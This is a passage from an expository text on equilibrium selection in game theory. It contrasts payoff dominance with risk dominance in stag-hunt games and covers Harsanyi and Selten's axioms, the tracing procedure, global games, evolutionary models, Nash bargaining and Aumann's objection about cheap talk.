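A theorist who finds best-reply invariance more convincing can use payoff dominance only as a tie-breaker, after first applying a criterion that depends only on best replies, such as risk dominance. In both G and G′, a player needs more confidence that the other will choose the same action to play A than to play B. A criterion that favours the safer equilibrium therefore selects B in both games, and the tie-breaker is not needed.

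Even using payoff dominance only to break ties isn't fully compatible with best-reply invariance. Consider a game in which two players get 1 each for matching, on A or on B, and 0 otherwise. A is the better reply when the other player chooses A with probability above 1/2, so the best replies favour neither equilibrium. If a sponsor pays each player 1 whenever the other plays A, the equilibrium in which both play A becomes worth 2 each, and the tie-breaker selects it. If the sponsor pays them for facing B instead, the tie-breaker selects the other equilibrium. The best replies are the same in both cases, so the rule treats best-reply-equivalent games differently. It satisfies only the weaker requirement that best replies determine the selection except when they tie.

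The opposite concession is to require invariance only under positive linear transformations. G′ isn't such a transformation of G, because the row player's payoffs of 0 and 3 in G both become 3 in G′, and multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant can't make two different numbers equal. Positive linear transformations preserve payoff dominance, so a rule can satisfy both requirements by selecting the payoff-dominant equilibrium where there is one and using some other scale-independent method where there isn't.

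Harsanyi and Selten chose payoff dominance over best-reply invariance, more because of what rational players can expect of each other than because of the contradiction. Van Damme notes that their solution is not best-reply invariant because it compares the payoffs of equilibria. As a result, the sponsor's payment can change what the solution recommends to both hunters, although it gives neither of them a new incentive.

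A theorist can keep more of best-reply invariance than that by requiring two games to have the same solution if they have the same best replies and each player ranks the equilibria in the same order. Payoff dominance can't conflict with this requirement, because it depends only on which combinations of strategies are equilibria and how each player ranks them. If the sponsor pays 0.5 for facing B, the equilibria of G become worth 4, 17/6 and 2.5 to each player. Their order is the same as before, so the rule must still select the same equilibrium. At a payment of 3 the order changes, and the rule may select a different one. Under this requirement, a change in payoffs that preserves best replies can change the solution only if it changes how some player ranks the equilibria. However, a tiny increase in the payment can sometimes change the solution, as when the sponsor raises it from just below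 2 to just above 2.

Restricting the games that the rule covers can also remove the conflict. In G′ the two players get equal payoffs in every cell of the table. Suppose the rule covers only two-by-two games with this property and two strict equilibria. To leave best replies unchanged, an extra payment to either player may depend only on the other player's choice. If the two players' payments must also be equal in every cell, they have to be constant. Rescaling one player's payoffs more than the other's would break the equality, and with two strict equilibria no such payments could restore it. So among these games, best replies determine the payoffs up to a common change of scale, and the payoff-dominant equilibrium can't change while the best replies stay the same. The game G isn't one of them, since a mismatch gives one hunter 0 and the other 3. Harsanyi and Selten wanted a theory for all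 games, so they could not have used this restriction.

The remaining possibility is to let the theory return several solutions, as Kohlberg and Mertens did. Van Damme lists best-reply invariance, in Mertens's version, among the requirements for such a theory. Strict equilibria pass all the tests of self-enforcement he surveys, so such a theory can accept both strict equilibria in G and both in G′ without contradiction.

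Payoff comparisons can play a part in deriving Nash equilibrium. In *An axiomatization of the Nash equilibrium concept*, Voorneveld (2019) derives it from three conditions. First, two games have the same solutions if the difference between them is "strategically irrelevant", such as a payoff term that depends only on the opponents' strategies. Second, a strategy combination is a solution if all players agree that it is optimal. Third, a player with a strategy that guarantees a constant payoff need not accept less in any solution.

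In G both players agree that it is best for both to play A, so that must be a solution. In G′ they agree that it is best for both to play B, so that must be a solution too. Since the games differ only by an opponent-dependent term, each must have both solutions, whereas a rule that allowed only one would lead to a contradiction. The agreement condition is weaker than payoff dominance, however, because it requires the theory to include the best equilibrium but not to exclude the others. The hunters therefore still don't know which equilibrium to expect.

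Other conditions on how solutions should relate across games also make it hard to narrow the list of equilibria. Brandl and Brandt (2024), in *An axiomatic characterization of Nash equilibrium*, prove that Nash equilibrium is the only concept that satisfies three axioms. First, players must give positive probability to a strictly dominant action. Second, a strategy combination that is a solution of two games must also be a solution of any weighted average of them. Third, when two actions are indistinguishable, players may shift probability between them freely, and deleting one makes no difference. Every refinement of Nash equilibrium therefore violates at least one of these axioms, and so does any rule that selects a single equilibrium in every game, whether it selects A or B in G.

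## Risk dominance, the rule that best-reply invariance leads to

A rule that ignores opponent-dependent terms can't use the fact that both hunters in G would prefer to hunt the stag, but it can use how sure each must be of the other before doing so. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, ask whether you would accept a bet that wins you $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and costs you $90,000 if that person declines. You both gain if you both accept, but accepting makes sense only if you are more than 90 per cent sure that the other person will too. Van Damme and Carlsson believe many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the other person first. Harsanyi and Selten's concept of risk dominance compares equilibria by how sure players must be of each other to play them.

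### Three equivalent measures

In a two-by-two game with strict equilibria (A, A) and (B, B), a player's deviation loss at an equilibrium is what that player loses by switching strategies while the other player does not. The equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' deviation losses risk-dominates the other. In G, each hunter loses 4 − 3 = 1 by leaving (A, A) and 2 − 0 = 2 by leaving (B, B). The products are 1 and 4, so (B, B) risk-dominates (A, A). In G′ the losses are 4 − 3 = 1 and 5 − 3 = 2, so the result is the same.

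Multiplying the losses makes the comparison independent of scale. If we double the column player's payoffs, both products double and their order stays the same. If we added the losses instead, the order could change, as it did for total payoffs.

We can also work with the probabilities at which the players are indifferent. Write aᵢ for player i's deviation loss at (A, A) and bᵢ for the loss at (B, B). Player i is indifferent between the two strategies when the other plays A with probability

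rᵢ = bᵢ/(aᵢ + bᵢ).

In G this is 2/3 for both players. The higher rᵢ is, the surer player i must be of the other before playing A. Van Damme measures the riskiness of an equilibrium by adding up these required probabilities, so that A risk-dominates B if r₁ + r₂ < 1. To see that this agrees with the product of losses, multiply both sides by (a₁ + b₁)(a₂ + b₂):

b₁(a₂ + b₂) + b₂(a₁ + b₁) < (a₁ + b₁)(a₂ + b₂).

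Cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves b₁b₂ < a₁a₂.

A unit square shows the same comparison geometrically. Its two sides measure the probabilities that the row player and the column player play A. Each equilibrium's stability region is the rectangle of points at which its strategy is the best reply for both players. A's region has area (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) and B's has area r₁r₂, so A's is larger exactly when r₁ + r₂ < 1. In G, A's region covers 1/9 of the square and B's covers 4/9. In the remaining 4/9, one player's best reply is A and the other's is B.

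The three measures also agree when the players' payoffs differ. Suppose that meeting at the concert is worth 5 to the row player and 1 to the column player, meeting at the football is worth 1 and 3, and failing to meet is worth nothing. The products of losses are 5 for the concert and 3 for the football. The row player will go to the concert if the column player is more than 1/6 likely to be there, while the column player needs a probability above 3/4, and these thresholds add up to 11/12, which is less than 1. The stability regions have areas of 5/24 for the concert and 3/24 for the football. So the concert risk-dominates the football, although neither payoff-dominates the other.

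### The axioms behind the comparison

Harsanyi and Selten proved that risk dominance is the only way of comparing the two strict equilibria of such a game that satisfies a short list of axioms. Van Damme's version has four. First, in any game, either one equilibrium dominates the other or they tie. Second, if the game is symmetric and the players prefer different equilibria, the equilibria tie. Third, two games with the same best-reply correspondence have the same ranking. The fourth axiom, payoff monotonicity, requires that if A dominates B or the two tie, then A dominates B after we raise some player's payoff at (A, A) and leave all other payoffs unchanged.

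To see how the axioms determine the ranking in G, start from the version of G with shared payoffs in the previous section, which contains only the deviation losses:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Best-reply invariance requires the ranking to be the same as in G. If we lower the row player's payoff at (B, B) from 2 to 1/2, both equilibria have a product of 1. Doubling all the row player's payoffs then makes (A, A) worth 2 and 1 and (B, B) worth 1 and 2, without affecting best replies. This is a Battle of the Sexes, so symmetry requires a tie. Undoing the doubling preserves the tie, and raising the row player's payoff at (B, B) back to 2 breaks it in favour of B, so B must dominate A in G.

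The same steps work for any losses. After we remove the opponent-dependent terms, the players get a₁ and a₂ at (A, A), b₁ and b₂ at (B, B), and 0 otherwise. If a₁a₂ = b₁b₂, we can divide the row player's payoffs by b₁ and the column player's by a₂, which makes the payoffs (a₁/b₁, 1) at (A, A) and (1, b₂/a₂) at (B, B). Since a₁/b₁ = b₂/a₂, swapping both the players and the strategies leaves the game unchanged, so the equilibria tie. If a₁a₂ > b₁b₂, we can lower a₁ until the equilibria tie, and monotonicity makes A dominant when we raise it again. The same argument makes B dominant if a₁a₂ < b₁b₂.

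Harsanyi and Selten's axioms describe the same comparison as van Damme's. They use three: invariance under isomorphism, best-reply invariance and payoff monotonicity. They don't need a separate symmetry axiom because a comparison that ignores names can't favour either equilibrium of a symmetric game in which the players prefer different ones, such as the Battle of the Sexes. Van Damme lists this consequence instead of invariance under isomorphism. His remaining axiom, that exactly one of the three possible relations holds, is part of what Harsanyi and Selten mean by a dominance relation.

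Without best-reply invariance, the other axioms do not rule out payoff dominance. A ranking that puts the payoff-dominant equilibrium first if there is one, and otherwise compares the products of losses, satisfies them. It gives a tie in a symmetric game where the players prefer different equilibria, and raising a player's payoff at an equilibrium can only help that equilibrium. But it violates best-reply invariance because it ranks A first in G and B first in G′. Best-reply invariance is therefore the axiom that excludes the order of priority Harsanyi and Selten adopted for their theory as a whole.

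The axioms compare equilibria and don't by themselves pick a solution when two equilibria tie. A selection rule for these games can choose the mixed equilibrium when there is a tie. This choice respects the symmetry of the Battle of the Sexes and depends only on best replies. So a rule can satisfy best-reply invariance, ignore names, and still select exactly one equilibrium in these games.

### Extending the comparison with the tracing procedure

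In larger games, a player can leave an equilibrium in several ways, and the best reply to an uncertain belief may be a strategy from neither of the two equilibria being compared, so multiplying two losses per equilibrium is not enough. Harsanyi and Selten define risk dominance for these games through an imagined reasoning process. The players start out knowing that one of the two equilibria is the solution, but not which one, and they adjust their expectations until those expectations form an equilibrium.

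The process needs a starting point. Each player supposes that the others already know the solution. The player gives probability z to the others all playing their parts of one equilibrium and 1 − z to them all playing their parts of the other, then finds a best reply. The other players don't know z, so they treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. In G, a hunter who gives probability z to the other playing A should play A if z is above 2/3. A third of the possible values are above 2/3, so each hunter initially expects the other to play A with probability 1/3.

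Now let a number t rise from 0 to 1. At each t, a player values a strategy by adding

(1 − t) × its expected payoff against the initial expectations

and

t × its expected payoff against what the others currently plan to do.

At t = 0 in G, A is worth 4 × 1/3 = 4/3 and B is worth 2 + 1/3 = 7/3, so both hunters plan to play B. At t = 1/2, A is worth half of 4/3 plus half of 0, or 2/3, because A earns nothing against a hunter who plans to play B. B is worth half of 7/3 plus half of 2, or 13/6. B is still worth more than A at every later t up to t = 1, where only the actual game counts. The procedure ends at (B, B), so B risk-dominates A.

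The result agrees with the earlier measures in every two-by-two game with two strict equilibria. Player 1 initially expects player 2 to play A with probability 1 − r₂, because player 2 would choose A for any z above r₂. A is then player 1's best reply if 1 − r₂ > r₁, or r₁ + r₂ < 1. The condition is the same for player 2, so both players initially plan the same strategy, and neither has a reason to change as t rises.

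With other initial expectations, the players can start with plans that don't match. Van Damme works out when each player changes plans in G. Suppose the row player expects the column player to play A with probability 0.8, while the column player expects the row player to play A with probability 0.5. At first, the row player plans A and the column player plans B. As t rises, each gives more weight to the other's actual plan. The row player would switch to B at t = 1/6, and the column player would switch to A at t = 1/3. The row player therefore switches first, after which both plan B and neither changes again. If the probabilities are instead 1 and 0.6, the column player switches first, at t = 1/6, and the procedure ends at (A, A).

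If the probabilities are 1 and 0.5, both players want to switch at t = 1/3, and following the plans leads to more than one equilibrium. Harsanyi and Selten therefore use a second version, which adds a small logarithmic penalty for giving any strategy a very low probability, then shrinks the penalty to zero. In this example, this version leads to the mixed equilibrium. Stephen Schanuel and colleagues later found problems in its original construction and showed how to fix them. The simpler linear version works for almost all initial expectations, and when it works, both versions give the same answer.

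Players could also go through a process of this kind by learning from experience. In *Learning, Tracing, and Risk Dominance*, Hendon, Jacobsen and colleagues study players of two-by-two games who start with a prior expectation and learn from play. As players give the prior more weight, the equilibrium they reach depends on the prior in almost the same way as under the tracing procedure.

The linear procedure depends only on best replies. At each t, a player chooses a best reply to the belief that the others will follow their current plans with probability t and behave as initially expected with probability 1 − t. The initial expectations also come from best replies. So if two games have the same best replies to every belief, the procedure starts from the same expectations, goes through the same plans and arrives at the same equilibrium in both.

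When a player has several opponents, these beliefs may be correlated, so that one opponent's choice gives information about another's. For instance, when forming initial expectations, a player believes that the others will either all play one equilibrium or all play the other. The procedure can therefore depend on best replies to correlated beliefs as well as to independent mixed strategies. Werner Güth objected that correlated beliefs poorly reflect the players' strategic position, and proposed letting a player's uncertainty about each opponent vary independently.

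Another difficulty is that risk dominance isn't always transitive outside two-by-two games. One equilibrium may risk-dominate a second, which risk-dominates a third, which risk-dominates the first, so comparing pairs doesn't single out a solution. Harsanyi and Selten's wider procedure replaces such unresolved candidates with another equilibrium. Harsanyi later proposed comparing all the equilibria at once. Güth and Bernd Kalkofen replaced risk dominance with resistance dominance, a transitive relation that takes into account how strongly each player would resist moving from one equilibrium to the other.

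### Selecting an equilibrium with noisy payoffs

The tracing procedure involves choices that a theorist might make differently, such as treating every value of z as equally likely. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, derive risk dominance in two-by-two games by a different method. They suppose that the players know the payoffs only approximately and examine what happens as the errors become very small.

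Consider this family of games, in which G is the case x = 2:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 4 | 0, x + 1 |
| **B** | x + 1, 0 | x, x |

The players initially think all values of x from −1 to 4 are equally likely. Each then observes x with a small error of their own. Whatever the other player does, A is better if x is below 0 and B is better if x is above 3. In between, both equilibria are strict.

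Suppose we have established that both players choose B when they observe more than some number y. A player who observes exactly y thinks that the other is as likely to have observed a higher number as a lower one. The other therefore has at most a 1/2 chance of playing A. If we call this chance q, the advantage of B over A is about

q(y + 1) + (1 − q)y − 4q = y − 3q,

which is at least y − 3/2. So if y is above 3/2, the player should choose B at y too, and also at slightly lower observations. We can begin just above 3, where B is certainly better, and repeat the argument until we reach 3/2. Starting below 0 and working upwards, the same reasoning shows that players choose A up to 3/2.

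The risk-dominant equilibrium also changes at this point. The deviation losses are 3 − x at (A, A) and x at (B, B), so A risk-dominates B when x is below 3/2. In G, where x is 2, players with nearly exact information choose B. They may be almost certain that both would do better with A, but they still choose B because each must consider what the other would do after a slightly higher observation, what that player would expect of someone with a higher one still, and so on up to observations at which B is dominant.

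For two-by-two games, the result doesn't depend much on how the errors are distributed or which payoffs are uncertain. It does depend on the players' observations having a common source, and on their initially considering it possible that either strategy is dominant. In their paper on stag hunts, van Damme and Carlsson show what can happen otherwise. Suppose that each of n hunters independently has a small probability ε of meeting an irresistible hare. Hunting the stag gives 1 if everyone does it and 0 if anyone doesn't, while a hunter who meets no hare and stays out saves effort worth λ. There is an equilibrium in which everyone who meets no hare hunts the stag, provided that

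(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ ≥ λ.

With two hunters and a 1 per cent chance of a hare, this holds for any λ up to 0.99. Nobody hunting the stag is also an equilibrium, so this kind of noise does not select either equilibrium. Van Damme and Carlsson conclude that the appropriate noise assumption depends on the situation.

One can also ask whether an equilibrium survives every kind of noise, even if other equilibria survive too. In *Generalized Potentials and Robust Sets of Equilibria*, Morris and Ui (2004) call an equilibrium robust if behaviour close to it remains an equilibrium in every game whose payoffs are almost always the original ones. They generalise a result of Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris. Suppose each player's part of an equilibrium is a best reply whenever the player believes the others will play their parts with at least a certain probability. If these probabilities add up to less than 1 across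 the players, the equilibrium is robust. In G, the total is 2/3 for B (1/3 for each hunter) and 4/3 for A. In two-by-two games with two strict equilibria, a total below 1 is equivalent to risk dominance.

### More than two hunters

Noise and the tracing procedure select different equilibria when there are more than two players. Suppose n hunters each choose between A, which yields a payoff of 1 if everyone chooses it and 0 otherwise, and B, which always yields some x between 0 and 1. The two strict equilibria are everyone choosing A and everyone choosing B.

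Under Harsanyi and Selten's definition, each hunter initially expects each of the others to choose A with probability 1 − x. These probabilities are independent, so the others all choose A with probability (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹. Since this is also the expected payoff of A, "everyone A" is risk-dominant if

(1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ > x.

With slight noise about x, a hunter should choose A only if

1/n > x.

This is because a hunter whose observation is exactly at the point where hunters switch from A to B doesn't know how it ranks among the n observations, and each rank is equally likely. With probability 1/n, all the others have observed lower numbers and so choose A. Each hunter therefore treats the others' choices as correlated, whereas the tracing procedure starts from independent expectations.

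Two other proposals give different answers. Güth suggested choosing the equilibrium with the largest product of deviation losses, even in games with many players. In this game, each hunter loses 1 − x by deviating from the equilibrium where everyone plays A, and x by deviating from the other equilibrium, so Güth's rule selects A whenever x is below 1/2, however many hunters there are. Güth and Kalkofen's resistance dominance selects A if A is the better choice for a hunter when each of the others independently plays A with probability 1/2. The table below shows the value of x below which each approach selects A.

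| Number of hunters | Product of losses | Tracing procedure | Noise | Resistance dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

If ten hunters can each get 0.15 by hunting hares, the tracing procedure selects the stag, while noise leads to the hares. It seems odd that the result of comparing products of losses doesn't depend on the number of hunters, since one defector is enough to spoil the hunt. But best-reply invariance doesn't exclude this rule, because we can calculate all four thresholds from best replies alone. In two-by-two games, best-reply invariance leads to a single comparison, but for larger groups a theorist also has to decide how a hunter's beliefs about each of the others should relate to one another.

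The noise threshold has a further justification. We can convert this game to shared payoffs, as we did with G. The shared payoff, called the potential, is 1 − nx if everyone chooses A and 0 if everyone chooses B. "Everyone A" maximises the potential when x < 1/n, the same condition as before. Morris and Ui report that an equilibrium uniquely maximising a potential is robust at least to noise in which players with unusual payoffs have a dominant strategy.

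*Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* covers games with any number of players and actions in which higher actions by some players make higher actions more attractive to the rest. As the noise vanishes, only one combination of strategies survives repeated elimination of dominated strategies, but in more complicated games, which one survives may depend on how the noise is distributed.

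Selten (1995), in *An axiomatic theory of a risk dominance measure for bipolar games*, again used axioms, this time to extend risk dominance to a wider class of games. In a bipolar game, each player has two strategies, and there are two strict equilibria with no strategies in common. Selten also required linear incentives, meaning that a player's gain from switching strategies depends linearly on the probabilities of the other players' strategies. A stag hunt meets this requirement if each additional hunter raises the payoff to hunting stag by the same amount, but not if there are three or more hunters and the hunt fails unless all of them join. Eleven axioms determine a measure of risk dominance for this class. It agrees with the product of losses in two-by-two games but can differ from Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure in larger ones. In the working paper, Selten described the measure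 as one element of a selection theory that was not yet fully specified.

### Populations that learn and make mistakes

Risk dominance also appears in models where players reason very little. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a finite population in which strategies that are currently more successful become more common. In every period, some players may also change strategy at random, which the paper calls mutation.

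If 30 hunters play G with one another in this way and all hunt stags, about ten must switch to hares at the same time before hares become the better choice. If all hunt hares, about twenty must switch to stags at the same time before stags become better. When each hunter switches at random with a small probability ε, the chance of leaving the stag equilibrium is roughly proportional to ε¹⁰ and the chance of leaving the hare equilibrium to ε²⁰. As ε approaches zero, the population spends almost all its time hunting hares, although both equilibria are stable without these random switches.

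In Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), each period's players come at random from a large population. Each player looks at a sample of past play and chooses a best reply to it, except for occasional mistakes. Without mistakes, play in many coordination games settles on one equilibrium, which Young interprets as a convention. Mistakes sometimes move society from one convention to another. As the probability of mistakes approaches zero, only some conventions remain in use for more than a vanishing share of the time. These are essentially the risk-dominant equilibria in two-by-two games, but not always in larger ones.

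The prediction concerns the very long run. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) cites Glenn Ellison's observation that random errors can take an extremely long time to cause a switch, though they take less time when the population can move through a series of nearby states. A group of hunters that starts with stags might therefore keep hunting them throughout any period of practical interest.

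The result also depends on the mutation rates. *Coalitional stochastic stability* describes James Bergin and Barton Lipman's theorem that suitable mutation rates can select any stable state. Suppose hunters switch from hares to stags with probability ε but from stags to hares with probability ε³. Leaving the stag equilibrium still takes ten mutations, but the probability of this is now proportional to ε³⁰, while the probability of leaving the hare equilibrium is still proportional to ε²⁰. The population therefore spends almost all its time hunting stags.

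These models ignore opponent-dependent terms by construction, so they give us no independent reason to ignore them. Harsanyi and Selten's axioms help explain why so many of the models arrive at risk dominance in two-by-two games. If a model also does not depend on how players and strategies are named, and favours an equilibrium more when its payoffs rise, risk dominance is the only comparison the axioms allow. Unequal mutation rates can change the result because they favour one strategy for a reason outside the payoffs.

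### Bargaining and the Nash product

Harsanyi and Selten wanted their theory to cover bargaining, and this influenced how they defined risk dominance. Suppose two people can share a dollar if they both write down the same split, and get nothing otherwise. Every split that gives both people something is a strict equilibrium. If only one player deviates from an agreed split, that player loses their whole share, so their deviation loss equals their payoff. Between any two such splits, the one with the larger product of payoffs therefore risk-dominates the other.

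If both players value money in proportion to its amount, an equal split has the largest product, 0.25, compared with 0.24 for a split of 60 to 40 cents. If instead the second player's utility is the square root of their share, the largest product gives two thirds of the dollar to the first player. The second player values the first few cents especially highly and so has more to lose, in relative terms, from holding out for a larger share. Every comparison uses the same product, so there can't be a cycle here in which each split risk-dominates the next.

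This is Nash's bargaining solution, which he proposed in the early 1950s. He derived it from axioms, and he also smoothed the bargaining game by making the players slightly uncertain about how much there was to divide. As the uncertainty vanished, only the equilibrium with the largest product was a necessary limit of equilibria of the smoothed games. Van Damme and Carlsson quote Harsanyi and Selten as writing that "the Nash property is not an unintended by-product of our theory."

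Payoff dominance can't choose among efficient splits, because more for one player means less for the other. If some possible agreements waste money, payoff dominance rules out any that leave both players with less than another agreement would. An agreement that gives both players more also has a larger Nash product, so the two criteria never disagree in these games.

An outside option makes the problem harder. Suppose the first player can take an amount α, between 0 and 1, instead of bargaining over the dollar. According to van Damme, Harsanyi and Selten's solution gives that player

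max(√α, 1/2)

and the second player the rest. An option worth 16 cents makes no difference, because its square root is 0.4 and the players split the dollar equally. An option worth 36 cents raises the first player's share to 60 cents, and one worth 64 cents raises it to 80. The option matters only if it is worth more than a quarter of the dollar.

If α were instead a payment that the first player automatically received when the bargainers didn't agree, the deviation losses at a split giving the first player s would be s − α and 1 − s. Their product is largest at s = (1 + α)/2, so even a payment of 16 cents would increase the first player's share to 58 cents. In Harsanyi and Selten's solution, by contrast, an outside option need not increase the first player's share if it is worth less than the player could expect without it.

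Harsanyi and Selten also applied the theory to transaction costs, to a seller facing several buyers, and to bargainers with private information. Van Damme reports that an object worth nothing to its seller and 1 to each buyer sells for 1/2 when there is one buyer and 3/5 when there are two. Private information can prevent agreement. In one example, two players divide a dollar, and only the second player knows whether he or she will receive nothing or a fixed amount if bargaining fails. When this amount is above about 81 cents, a second player who would receive it proposes to keep the whole dollar. The first player proposes something else, so they don't agree, although some split would have made both better off.

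Some applications have results that are hard to interpret. Güth and Selten studied the sale of an artwork that might be a forgery, where only the seller knows whether it is genuine. At certain values, a small change in the game makes the price jump, and they admitted they couldn't give a plausible intuitive explanation for the jumps.

Payoff dominance and risk dominance can conflict when players choose between a joint deal and a safe alternative. Suppose two firms can each earn 1 from a contract if both prepare for it. A firm that doesn't prepare earns x from other work, whatever the other firm does, and a firm that prepares alone earns nothing. The contract is better for both firms whenever x is below 1, but it is risk-dominant only when x is below 1/2. If x is 0.6, each firm earns 0.4 more from the contract than from other work, but loses 0.6 if it prepares alone, so payoff dominance selects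 the contract and risk dominance selects the other work.

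## Why Harsanyi and Selten kept payoff dominance, and why Harsanyi later gave it up

Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory selects the contract in this example. If one of two candidate equilibria gives every player more, it takes priority, and risk dominance matters only if neither payoff-dominates the other. No amount of risk can outweigh the payoff advantage. Suppose a hunter in G who goes after the stag alone loses 1,000 instead of getting nothing. It then makes sense to play A only if a hunter is more than 99.9 per cent sure that the other will too. But each hunter still gets 4 when both play A and 2 when both play B, so the theory still selects A.

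### Why rational players might trust each other

Van Damme describes risk dominance as resting on strictly individualistic considerations. Each hunter decides what to do while unsure about the other. To give payoff dominance priority, Harsanyi and Selten had to assume that rational players can also rely on collective rationality, each trusting the others to do their part in what is best for all.

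According to Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, Harsanyi and Selten held that risk matters only when players are unsure what the others will do. They thought that if one equilibrium is better for everyone, it is obvious what all the players should do, so rational players won't be unsure. In G, a hunter who is certain that the other will play A gets 4 by playing A and 3 by playing B, and needn't worry about hunting the stag alone.

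However, this removes the risk only if each hunter already expects the other to follow payoff dominance. If each expected the other to follow risk dominance, they would be just as certain of the other's choice, and B would be the best reply. So we still need a reason to think that rational players expect each other to follow payoff dominance.

One possible reason for players to hold the principle of payoff dominance is that they would do better by holding it. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, discusses the charge that a theory of rationality can be self-defeating, because people who follow it may satisfy their preferences less well than people who follow some "irrational" principle. In G, two hunters get 2 each if they both follow risk dominance and 4 each if they both follow payoff dominance. But if only one hunter switches from risk dominance to payoff dominance, that hunter gets 0 instead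 of 2, so the benefit depends on both switching, which neither can bring about alone.

### Aumann's objection

If the hunters could talk first, it seems they would agree to hunt the stag, and each would have a reason to keep the agreement if the other did. Robert Aumann challenged this in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990).

Suppose the row hunter promises to play A. If the row hunter intends to play A, they want the column hunter to play A too, since they then get 4 instead of 0. If they intend to play B, they still want the column hunter to play A, since they then get 3 instead of 2. They would make the same promise either way, so the column hunter learns nothing from it. If the column hunter thought before the promise that the row hunter was 50 per cent likely to play A, that probability doesn't change, and A is worth 2 to the column hunter while B is worth 2.5. The same applies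 to any promise the column hunter makes in return, so the two can agree to hunt the stag and then both hunt hares.

This assumes that the row hunter has already decided before speaking. A hunter who speaks before deciding, and expects the other to believe the promise, does better to keep it, getting 4 instead of 3. It is therefore consistent for the hunters to believe each other's promises and keep their own, but also for them to ignore the promises and play B. Talking leaves them with the same two possibilities as before, and they still need a reason to expect one rather than the other.

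Harsanyi and Selten accepted Aumann's point in the postscript to their book. Van Damme reports that they wrote that free communication might not help, and that players can't be expected to achieve payoff dominance unless it "is part of the rationality concept they are using" from the start. They kept payoff dominance as part of that concept but, according to Gold and Colman, regarded this as an unsatisfactory, temporary solution.

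Payoff dominance is then an axiom about rational players, so we no longer have to derive it from anything they might say to each other. The axiom is consistent, because two hunters who know they both accept it will each expect the other to choose A, and A is the best reply to A. But a theorist could make risk dominance part of rationality in the same way, and each hunter would then expect the other to choose B.

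### When a promise is informative

Whether a promise is informative depends on a part of the payoffs that we ignore under best-reply invariance. In G′, where the sponsor pays 3 for facing B, each hunter wants the other to match their action. Each hunter therefore has a reason to announce their real intention, and the other has a reason to believe it.

Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin, in their 1996 article *Cheap Talk*, distinguish two properties of a message about what the speaker will do. It is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed has a reason to act on it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A promise to play A is self-committing in both G and G′, because A is the best reply to A in both, but it is self-signalling only in G′.

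The table shows what happens as the sponsor's payment for facing B increases from zero. Best replies are the same throughout.

| Payment | Better equilibrium for both | A hunter who intends A wants the other to play | A hunter who intends B wants the other to play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | A | A | A |
| Between 1 and 2 | A | A | B |
| Between 2 and 4 | B | A | B |
| More than 4 | B | B | B |

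Aumann's objection applies to promises to play A in the first row, which includes G. It doesn't apply in the second row, although A is still payoff-dominant and B is still risk-dominant. At a payment of 1.5, the hunters get 4 each from the stag and 3.5 each from hares, and a promise to hunt the stag is informative. In the last row, both hunters always want the other to play B, so a promise to play B is uninformative even though B is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. So the objection is about whether players can learn from each other's promises, and it doesn't by itself favour the safer equilibrium.

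A defender of best-reply invariance can accept all of this. Once the hunters can talk, a strategy includes what to say and how to respond to what the other says. The sponsor's payment is then no longer an opponent-dependent term, because what I say can affect which action you take. Suppose your strategy is to believe me and do whatever I announce. My best reply in G is to announce A and play it, for a payoff of 4. In G′ it is to announce B and play it, for a payoff of 5. Because the best replies differ, best-reply invariance allows the two games with talk to have different solutions, and it requires the same solution only when the hunters have to choose in silence.

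### Harsanyi's new theory

Harsanyi later went further than the postscript. Gold and Colman, citing a footnote in his 1995 paper, report that Aumann's argument convinced him to abandon payoff dominance altogether. That paper, *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi, 1995), proposes a different way to find a solution. The theorist first measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, then uses these measures to estimate a theoretical probability that each equilibrium will emerge. If a single equilibrium has the highest probability, it is the solution.

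Van Damme points out two changes from the 1988 theory. Harsanyi no longer compares the equilibria's payoffs, and he compares the risks of all the equilibria at once instead of in pairs. Every equilibrium gets a number, so the cycles that can arise with risk dominance can't occur.

For example, we can measure a player's incentive to use a strategy by the share of the other player's mixed strategies to which it is the best reply. In G and G′, multiplying the two players' shares gives the areas of the stability regions from the previous section. B's region is larger in both games, so B is the solution to both.

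The same measure can be applied to Morris and Ui's game g(x, y), which has three strict equilibria. Strategies 1 and 3 are each the best reply to 1/6 of the possible mixed strategies, and strategy 2 is the best reply to the other 2/3. Multiplying the two players' shares gives 1/36, 16/36 and 1/36 for the three equilibria. If we consider only these equilibria, the probability is 8/9 that both play 2, and 1/18 each that both play 1 or both play 3. The solution is for both to play 2, whatever x and y are, so players of g(1000, 1) again miss the equilibrium worth 1,000 each.

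Two equilibria can tie for the highest probability. In the Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 3 and 1, both strict equilibria have a product of 3/16. Choosing a single solution then requires another rule, a problem Harsanyi's paper also discusses.

Dropping payoff dominance would make no difference in many of the games to which Harsanyi and Selten applied their theory. For example, risk dominance already determines how players divide a dollar. Van Damme also mentions a model he studied with Güth, in which productive workers can use education to distinguish themselves from unproductive ones. Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects the equilibrium that the productive workers like best, without using payoff dominance.

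Harsanyi's change goes further than Aumann's objection requires. A theorist could keep payoff dominance for games in which a promise to play the better equilibrium would be self-signalling, and use risk dominance elsewhere. This rule would select B in G, A if the sponsor paid 1.5, and B in G′. The theorist would have to explain why players who can't talk should care whether their promises would have been informative. But someone who gives up payoff dominance only because promises to play A are uninformative in G doesn't have that reason to give it up when the payment is 1.5.

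### What the Hi-Lo game shows

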